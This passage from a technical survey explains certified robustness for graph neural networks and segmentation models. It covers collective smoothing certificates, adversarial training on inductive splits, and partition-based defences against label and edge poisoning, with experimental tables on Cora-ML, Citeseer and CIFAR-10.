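As with message interception, the guarantee for v holds if this is less than half the gap between the top two classes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each path adds a fixed amount of damage. Finding the worst attack is again a budget problem, in which the attacker chooses where to place the ρ · τ links. With two layers, the problem contains products of unknowns, because an injected node can send its message through another injected node and the attacker chooses both links.

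Lai and colleagues relax this to a linear program in two ways. The standard relaxation introduces a new variable for each product, so the number of variables grows with the square of ρ. Their version first adds up each injected node's links to other injected nodes, so the number of variables grows only in proportion to ρ. It also gives better bounds and took about a minute for 140 injected nodes.

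The table shows certified ratios for p_e = 0.9 and p_n = 0.8, with 100 targets drawn at random from the correctly classified test nodes. Each injected node could have six links on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer. The collective results come from the better relaxation.

| Injected nodes | Cora-ML, separate | Cora-ML, collective | Citeseer, separate | Citeseer, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
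| 50 | 0% | 89.4% | 0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 80.0% | 0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 81.2% |

The abrupt fall in the separate columns follows from the formula. With s = 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02, even a unanimous vote loses its guarantee once 35 injected nodes link directly to the target, because 1 − 0.98³⁵ is just over one half. An attacker with 50 injected nodes can therefore remove the guarantee of any single node. But 140 injected nodes on Cora-ML have only 840 links between them, enough for 24 nodes at 35 links each. The relaxed program counts 27 of the 100 targets as lost.

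With 20 injected nodes, no target can receive more than 20 direct links. An attack needs 35 to change a target's prediction, so every target is safe. The relaxed program still counts a target with 20 links as more than half lost, which is why the separate certificates do better in the first row. Lai and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, which requires no extra random copies.

These percentages also depend on the number of targets, because the attacker's links can overwhelm roughly 24 nodes whether the defender cares about 100 nodes or all 2,810. Lai and colleagues found that the collective certificate gained even more when every node was a target.

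This matters for the comparison with the structure-blind baseline, which an injected node cannot affect. In the tests of Gosch and colleagues, that baseline reached 70.4% accuracy on Citeseer. If only 81.2% of its correct predictions survive, a smoothed network would need an accuracy of about 87% to match the baseline, which is higher than any network achieved in those tests. If the whole graph is the target, the loss could be small enough for the network to remain more accurate than the baseline. Lai and colleagues discarded all noise settings that made the network less accurate than such a baseline before the attack. Even so, at the settings in the table, only 2% of the messages between direct neighbours get through.

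### When influence fades but never stops

APPNP and graph transformers draw on the whole graph, so their receptive fields cannot limit how many predictions an attack can change. Each prediction may still depend mostly on a small region. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing*, Schuchardt and colleagues call such models softly local and use the strength of the noise to derive a robustness guarantee from this soft locality.

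With ordinary smoothing, certifying predictions collectively guarantees the same number of them as certifying each one separately. Smoothing guarantees each prediction against any change smaller than some radius, wherever the change falls, so one change that exceeds the radii of many predictions can void all their guarantees at once.

Localised smoothing uses different noise for different outputs. To classify a node, the defender adds little noise to its own region, which preserves the information that matters most, and more noise to distant regions. The certificate for output n then has the form

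sum of w_nd · |x′_d − x_d|^p over all inputs d < η_n

The exponent p depends on how one measures changes. The weight w_nd is small where the noise is strong, so the attacker needs a larger change there to cause the same damage. For normally distributed noise, p is 2, w_nd is 1 divided by the noise's variance, and η_n is the square of Φ⁻¹ of the top class's vote share.

Suppose an input has two regions, each with one output centred on it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in an output's own region and 1 in the other, and each output's top class gets 85% of the votes. The weights are then 16 and 1, and η is about 1.07. An attacker can defeat one guarantee with a change of size 0.26 in that output's region, but defeating both takes a total size of about 0.36, spread over the two regions. Between these sizes, counting the guarantees separately gives zero robust outputs, while the collective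 guarantee gives one. A linear program finds the worst division of the budget, much as for strict receptive fields.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested this with APPNP on Citeseer. They divided the graph into five clusters and deleted attributes at higher rates in clusters less closely related to the one being classified. With the same total number of random copies, this balanced accuracy and robustness better than uniform noise did, especially against attribute deletions. In some cases accuracy was more than seven percentage points higher. Their average radius here counts only correct predictions and uses a different formula, so it can't be compared with the 351.73 above.

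### Pixels also share one input

Ordinary image classifiers and node classifiers differ in both the type of data and the number of predictions per input. Image segmentation separates these two differences because it works on images but predicts a label for each pixel. The labels of nearby pixels depend on overlapping parts of the picture, so an attacker can change one pixel's label by altering other pixels, but must use the same altered picture against all of them. Conversely, a network that predicts one class for a whole protein graph makes only one prediction, so a collective certificate adds nothing.

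*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out that robustness research has paid less attention to segmentation than to image classification. The standard smoothing method is SegCertify, by Fischer and colleagues. It labels a pixel only if the top class wins more than a share τ of the votes, with τ at least one half, and otherwise abstains, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes. All labelled pixels then share one guarantee, which covers changes smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) by the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

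The chance that at least one guarantee is false also grows with the number of predictions. If each pixel's guarantee had a 1% chance of being wrong, a picture of 100,000 pixels could contain about 1,000 false guarantees. SegCertify therefore uses a stricter test for each pixel, which keeps the chance of any false guarantee low but makes it abstain on more pixels. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes these abstentions as a key limitation.

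SegCertify treats pixels separately, so Schuchardt and colleagues could test whether the attacker's budget problem also helps with images. They used U-Net, a common segmentation network, on 100 photographs. With the same number of random copies per pixel, one version with localised smoothing had an average radius of 0.25, compared with 0.24 for uniform noise. Its segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 6.1 percentage points higher than the 46.3% for uniform noise.

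But localised smoothing divided each picture into 15 regions and needed a separate set of noisy copies for each region. With the same total number of copies, uniform noise did better over most of the range, and localised smoothing kept its advantage only for some of the most accurate models. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that U-Net is local enough to benefit, but often not enough to make up for the extra sampling. When they forced the network to segment each quarter of the picture without seeing the rest, localised smoothing did clearly better. The method suits node classifiers better because they rely more on nearby data.

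### One set of false labels for all nodes

An attacker may have to trade off some predictions against others even when nodes don't have separate receptive fields. A false training label can affect every prediction, but the attacker has to choose one set of false labels for all of them. A label that pushes one node towards the wrong class may push another towards the right one.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) measured how much this helps. It computed the exact worst case for infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to that of a support vector machine, a simpler classifier. In one test, on a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers and four false labels, none of the graph neural networks' predictions could be certified when each node was considered separately. When all nodes had to face the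 same four false labels, more than 40% of the predictions survived the worst case for every network compared.

The collective count also changed which network looked best. With two false labels, APPNP had the highest separate certified ratio, but SGC, a GCN without the ReLU, had the highest collective one. The collective ratio fell steeply at first but hardly changed between three and six false labels. For a GCN, it dropped from 86% with one false label to 56% with two and 47% with three, but was the same with four and five. Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know what causes this plateau. Exact answers take a lot of computation, so their collective tests on real graphs used samples of only 50 nodes.

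*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the collective approach to text. It considers classifiers that are each trained on a separate part of the data and predict by vote, and it bounds the share of test points that stay correct when the attacker has a single poisoning budget for all the test points.

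## What changes when training and test nodes share one graph?

A network trained on the Cora citation graph receives the labels of only 140 papers, but the attributes and citations of all 2,708, including the test papers. In this setting, called transductive learning, the unlabelled test nodes are present during training and the task is to predict their classes. In inductive learning, the test nodes join the graph only after training or belong to a different graph. Image classifiers usually learn inductively, because the test images play no part in training.

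When training and test nodes share one graph, the defender in a test-time attack has already seen the clean version of everything the attacker will change. In a poisoning attack, there may be no clean version, and one false edge can affect both the trained weights and the graph on which the network makes its predictions.

### A stored copy of the clean graph

Adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked inputs, is one of the few defences that have held up well on images. On a graph, it looks for the weights θ that solve

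minimise over θ: the maximum over G′ in B(G) of the sum of loss(f_v(G′), y_v) over all labelled nodes v

Here y_v is the label of v. Nobody can find this maximum exactly for a large graph, so practitioners attack the current network at every training step and train on the perturbed graph.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, list eight earlier papers that apply this defence to graphs. All eight tested it transductively, and in that setting a trivial defence is perfect. The defender saves the clean graph G during training. Whatever graph G′ arrives later, the defender runs the network on G instead:

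f̃(G′) = f(G)

On the six-node path, an attacker can flip t and a, but this classifier still computes a score of 1 for t. Its accuracy is the same with or without an attack. Gosch and colleagues prove that if f has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, then f̃ also has the lowest possible error under attack. Storing the graph therefore solves the problem that adversarial training was meant to solve.

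Storing the graph is a sensible defence if it never changes for legitimate reasons, because the defender can keep the old predictions. The defence fails when new nodes, such as papers or users, arrive, since the stored graph has no entry for them. In the inductive setting, the error is an average over nodes the defender has not yet seen, and the proof no longer applies.

Earlier work often combined adversarial training with self-training, which can come close to storing the graph, although nobody had proposed doing that as a defence. In self-training, a first network trains on the labelled nodes and predicts classes for all the others. A second network trains on every node, using these predictions as pseudo-labels where real labels are missing. In a transductive test, the pseudo-labels cover the test nodes and come from the clean graph, so the second network trains on the answers it should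 give after the attack.

To measure this leak, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with self-training, adversarial training, both or neither, and let an attacker change 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could make the network less robust, and adding it to self-training helped only slightly. They found the same pattern with other networks, graphs and attack strengths.

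They also trained a more flexible network, GPRGNN, using pseudo-labels and an attacker who could make as many changes as the graph has edges. Its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant even under severe attacks, while the accuracy of a GCN trained the same way fell rapidly. GPRGNN had learned to ignore the edges and predict each node's pseudo-label from its attributes.

The same leak may account for part of the gain from Zügner and Günnemann's robust training, although their certificates remain valid proofs.

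### Tests on nodes that arrive later

For a fairer test, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph. They labelled 20 nodes per class for training, set aside 10% of all nodes for testing and used the rest as unlabelled training data. They added the test nodes to the graph only after training, then ran the attack. Self-training is harmless here because the pseudo-labels no longer include the test nodes.

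GPRGNN first computes a matrix H of class scores from each node's own attributes and then combines the scores of nodes up to ten links away:

Z = softmax(γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H)

Training determines the weights γ₀ to γ₁₀. If all of them except γ₀ are zero, the network is a baseline that ignores graph structure. APPNP has a similar form but fixes these weights in advance, so adversarial training cannot change how much weight it gives to distant nodes.

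Gosch and colleagues used two attacks that try to lower accuracy on many nodes at once. Both treat each possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1, use the loss gradient to update a random selection of these numbers, and then round the numbers to 0 or 1. One attack has only a global budget. The other also has a local budget of half a node's edges, rounded down, so it cannot add or remove edges at a node that has only one.

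The table shows accuracy on Citeseer, averaged over three random splits. The global budget is 25% of the test nodes' edges, counted as half the sum of their degrees.

| Network | Training | No attack | Attack with local budget | Attack without local budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Standard | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | Adversarial, with local budget | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | Standard | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
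| GPRGNN | Adversarial, with local budget | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial, without local budget | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Adversarial training therefore works on unseen nodes if the network can adjust how it uses its neighbours. The gain was similar on Cora-ML, where the attack with a local budget lowered the accuracy of a standard GCN from 82.5% to 48.5% and that of the adversarially trained GPRGNN from 83.3% to 74.4%. A better attack could lower the accuracies under attack further, because they are measured results and not proven bounds.

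Adversarial training also improved certified accuracy. On Citeseer, with the randomised smoothing of Bojchevski and colleagues, GPRGNN's certified accuracy against three added edges was 44.1% with standard training and 69.1% with adversarial training. A standard GCN reached only 1.7%. At the noise rates used, the smoothing adds about 21 random edges to each node, so only a network that relies little on any one edge can do well.

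Adversarial training can make a network rely too little on edges. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN without a local budget on the Karate Club graph, a small social network, it learned to ignore the edges almost entirely. An attacker without a local budget can rewire whole neighbourhoods, which makes the edges uninformative during training. With a local budget, the network was robust but still used information from neighbouring nodes. On arXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, adversarial training doubled the number of edge changes needed to push accuracy below that of an MLP. This measure is more useful than accuracy after an attack because a network that ignores the edges cannot score well on it.

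### One poisoned item, one vote

An attacker who poisons the training data can do a lot of damage with very few changes. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite an attack in which a single false label lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than 17% on a small version of Cora-ML.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides the leading provable defence against poisoning for images. It divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each and lets them vote. To assign an image to a part, it adds up the image's pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k. This assignment depends only on the image, so adding or removing one image changes one part and at most one vote. The vote margin between the top two classes then gives the number of poisoned images that a prediction can withstand, as in the votes over subgraphs described earlier.

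Neural network training normally involves randomness, which could change the votes of classifiers trained on parts that the attacker has not touched. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each part before training and fix the random seed, so that the same data always produce the same classifier.

They also have a second version for attackers who can change labels but not images. In it, each classifier can use all the training images but only the labels in its own part. The next table compares the two versions on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The "withstood" columns give the largest attack for which at least half the test images are still provably classified correctly.

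| Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy, first version | Insertions or deletions withstood | Accuracy, labels-only version | Label flips withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

More parts allow a larger margin but leave each classifier with less data. In the first version, the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the gain. In the second, a classifier with only 50 labels still reaches 75.8% accuracy by itself, because it has learned what the pictures look like from all 50,000 images. The result of 392 flips therefore depends on clean unlabelled images as much as on dividing the labels.

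Later work also suggests that learning from few labels is important. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training item in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each classifier uses the most data-efficient learner available. Improving the defence would then mainly require classifiers that need less data.

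### Too few labels and edges to divide

Gosch and colleagues' 2026 work on poisoning shows that the vote does not require independent training items, only that each item an attacker could poison belongs to one part and that no other such item affects which part that is. They assign labels and edges to parts by hashing node attributes. An edge's part depends on the attributes of both its endpoints, so the attributes must be clean. The proof still holds for graphs, but the method is less accurate on them.

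In a defence against false labels, each part contains the whole graph, with all attributes and edges, but only a share of the labels. If 40% of Cora-ML's 2,810 papers have labels and the defender makes 281 parts, each part has about 4 labels. Cora-ML has seven classes, so every classifier lacks examples of at least three of them. Even a unanimous vote of the 281 classifiers would withstand only 140 false labels.

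Using fewer parts does not solve the problem. In the experiments, 843 papers (30%) had labels, so each of 80 parts had about ten. The vote's accuracy was just over 20% with 100 parts and close to 40% with 80, compared with 79% for a GCN trained on all the labels.

Gosch and colleagues cite the 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 as evidence that dividing the data works for images, but that result comes from the version of the defence that learns from all the unlabelled images. Each classifier also had five labels per class, while dividing Cora-ML into 80 parts leaves about one and a half, because a small graph has few labels to begin with. The graph is not at a disadvantage in relative terms, since the 40 flips that 80 classifiers could withstand at most are 4.7% of Cora-ML's labels, while 392 flips are 0.8% of CIFAR-10's.

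Edges run out even sooner. An average Cora-ML paper has 5.7 edges, so splitting the graph into 50 parts leaves it about 0.11 in each. With so few edges, each GCN in effect becomes an MLP. Accuracy fell below that of an MLP at about 30 parts, and the certificate is trivial with more parts than that.

### Pseudo-labels and predicted edges

Gosch and colleagues fill the gaps separately within each part. For labels, they first use label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, and give pseudo-labels to the 50 highest-scoring unlabelled nodes in each class. They then train a graph neural network on the enlarged set, add its 50 most confident predictions per class, and train a final network on all the labels and pseudo-labels. Label propagation comes first because it has no weights to train, so it can work with only ten labels.

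One false label may now produce hundreds of false pseudo-labels, but they all stay in the same part and can change only one vote. Self-training on test nodes, which spoiled the earlier evaluations, is legitimate here because the pseudo-labels come from data that the attacker may already have poisoned, so they contain no information about a clean version of it, and because the proof covers any effect they have.

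When an attacker could change only labels, this raised the vote's accuracy to about 80% for three types of graph neural network, roughly double the accuracy of a GCN vote with 80 parts on Cora-ML. The certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the number of false labels grew. The method worked with 500 parts on PubMed, where each part has about 12 labels for only three classes.

The neighbourhood helps the defender here because citations usually connect papers of the same class, so a few labels can spread to hundreds of papers. Images have no such links, so Levine and Feizi had to learn the similarities between images from the pixels. This advantage depends on clean edges, because all the parts share them and one false edge could alter every vote.

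To protect against false edges, the method divides the edges into parts and gives every part all the labels. A first network predicts the classes, and the method adds edges between the nodes that that network most confidently places in the same class. A second network then trains on the enlarged graph. With 800 parts, accuracy was about 76%. An MLP reaches 74.0% on Cora-ML and 73.1% on PubMed, so there is room for only a small improvement on those graphs.

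Much of that improvement may have little to do with citations. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so each of 800 parts contains about ten real ones. The method can add up to twenty times as many edges as the original graph, or about 160,000, and the first network has to choose them almost entirely by the nodes' attributes. The second network therefore works on a graph made up almost entirely of predicted similarities rather than real citations.

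This would also explain why Gosch and colleagues could increase the number of parts without losing much accuracy. If real edges contribute almost nothing, dividing them further should not reduce accuracy much. A stronger baseline than the plain MLP would be the same procedure without any real edges. It would be robust to any number of edge changes and might be just as accurate.

If both labels and edges may be false, the defender has to divide both into parts. Accuracy was then about 67%. PubMed was large enough for 250 parts, but the defender could use only about ten on the smaller graphs, where hardly any predictions had a certificate against even one false label or edge.

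Both remedies assume that linked nodes tend to share a class. On artificial graphs, they began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora the share is 81%. In a graph where fraudsters mostly link to honest users, label propagation would spread the wrong classes.

Predicting edges is also slow. When the method added as many edges as the original graph has, one part took 1.9 seconds on Cora-ML and 67.8 seconds on arXiv. For 800 parts, that is about 25 minutes on Cora-ML and 15 hours on arXiv, and the method usually adds far more edges. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the edge certificate does not scale to arXiv. The label certificate does, taking about 41 seconds per part.

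They also tested whether the certificates understate the true robustness. False edges designed to mislead a single GCN had almost no effect on a vote of 800 classifiers. But an attacker who knew how the defender had divided the edges could choose more effective ones, and no established method exists for building such an attack. The true robustness could therefore lie anywhere between the certified level and the level measured in this test.

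### Labelled nodes appear in every part

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* introduced PGNNCert, whose broader guarantee is meant to cover false edges, added and deleted nodes, and rewritten attributes. PGNNCert divides the graph using Li and Wang's edge-centric and node-centric methods, but trains a separate classifier on each part.

With fixed weights, a new edge between u and v alters at most one vote for any target under the node-centric division. Training can raise this to two, because the edge affects v in one part and u in another. If both nodes have labels, both changes enter the training loss and alter the weights of two classifiers, so each false edge counts twice against the margin. With 60 parts, the margin can never exceed 30 votes, so the node-centric version can certify robustness to at most 15 false edges.

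With 60 parts on Cora-ML, the node-centric version of PGNNCert had an ordinary accuracy of 67.5% and a certified accuracy of 58.8% at its perturbation size of 25. An undefended GCN reached 73% on the same data. Gosch and colleagues compared only the node-centric version with an MLP, and that version is at a disadvantage because it counts false edges twice. However, the edge-centric version was no more accurate before an attack when both used a GCN, so it would probably also do worse than the MLP.

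They also criticise how PGNNCert's proof handles rewritten attributes. The proof relies on a node without edges sending no messages, so changing it should not affect how the network trains on other nodes. But every part contains every node, so a rewritten node with a label contributes its own term to the training loss in every part, even where it has no edges, and may change all the classifiers. The paper rules out adding or deleting labelled nodes but not rewriting their attributes.

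The proof of the attribute guarantee holds for unlabelled nodes other than the target, so Gosch and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that the guarantee applies only to networks that classify whole graphs. However, an MLP trained on the labelled nodes is also unaffected by any change to those unlabelled nodes, by added nodes and by false edges. For node classification, the MLP therefore has every guarantee that PGNNCert can validly give, however large the attack.

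The method is better suited to datasets in which each training example is a separate graph. Each part then drops the nodes that have no edges in it, so a rewritten node cannot appear in every part. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs, the edge-centric version had a certified accuracy of 51.8% against five false edges, compared with 20.5% for bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the graphs.

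### The exact effect of false labels

A vote can only give a conservative guarantee for the group of classifiers, not for a single network. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead compute the exact effect of the worst false labels on one network. This is difficult because the network's weights depend on the labels the attacker chooses, so the search for the worst labels contains a second optimisation problem, which is training the network.

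They solve it by using the equivalence between infinitely wide networks and support vector machines. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for t is the sign of

p_t = sum of y_i · α_i · Q_ti over all labelled nodes i

Q_ti measures how similarly the network's outputs at t and i respond to a small change in the weights, averaged over random starting weights. It takes the neighbourhoods of both nodes into account. The labels do not affect it, so it can be calculated once. Training only has to find the numbers α_i, each between 0 and a constant C, by minimising

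½ · (sum of y_i y_j α_i α_j Q_ij over all pairs i, j) − (sum of α_i over all i)

If C is small enough, every α_i equals C whatever the labels are, and the prediction is a vote of the labels weighted by Q_ti. Suppose three labelled nodes have Q_ti values of 3, 2 and 1 and labels +1, +1 and −1. Then p_t = C(3 + 2 − 1) = 4C. Flipping the first label gives −2C, which changes the prediction. Flipping only the second gives 0, which is on the boundary. Sorting the nodes by Q_ti would find the worst flips.

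For larger C, a false label also changes the α_i of other nodes, so sorting fails. Sabanayagam and colleagues then proceed in three steps:

1. They express the attack as a search for the false labels, within the budget, that push p_t furthest towards the other class, with the α_i that training on those labels would produce.
2. The training problem is convex, so they can replace it with a list of equations and inequalities that hold exactly at its solution (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions).
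3. The remaining products contain a label that is either +1 or −1. Linear inequalities can represent them exactly, much as they represent a message multiplied by a 0/1 edge.

The result is a mixed-integer program, like the one Hojny and colleagues use for edges. Every step is exact, so if the program finds that a prediction can change, some set of false labels does change it.

The exact method is practical only for small problems because its program needs an extra variable for every pair of labelled nodes. Cora-ML, with 843 labelled nodes, would need about 710,000 of these variables. Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 100 to 200 labelled nodes in one place and at 20 to 40 in another.

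The guarantee also weakens for networks of finite width. If the narrowest layer has w units, the difference from the infinite case is, with high probability, at most proportional to ln w/√w. Raising w from 100 to 10,000 reduces this bound by a factor of only five. The GCNs in the voting experiments had 8 hidden values per node, so the infinite case gives little information about them.

On a small version of Cora-ML with two classes and 5% of the labels false, the vote with pseudo-labels reached a certified accuracy of 66.5% and the exact method 68.7%, although the vote's result varied by about 18 points between runs. With 10% false, the vote reached 36.2% and the exact method 32.6%. The exact method leaves no predictions undecided, so the other two thirds of its predictions at 10% were either wrong from the start or open to a real attack. The vote did slightly better at 10% even with its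 cautious bound, which suggests that dividing the labels made the classifier itself more robust.
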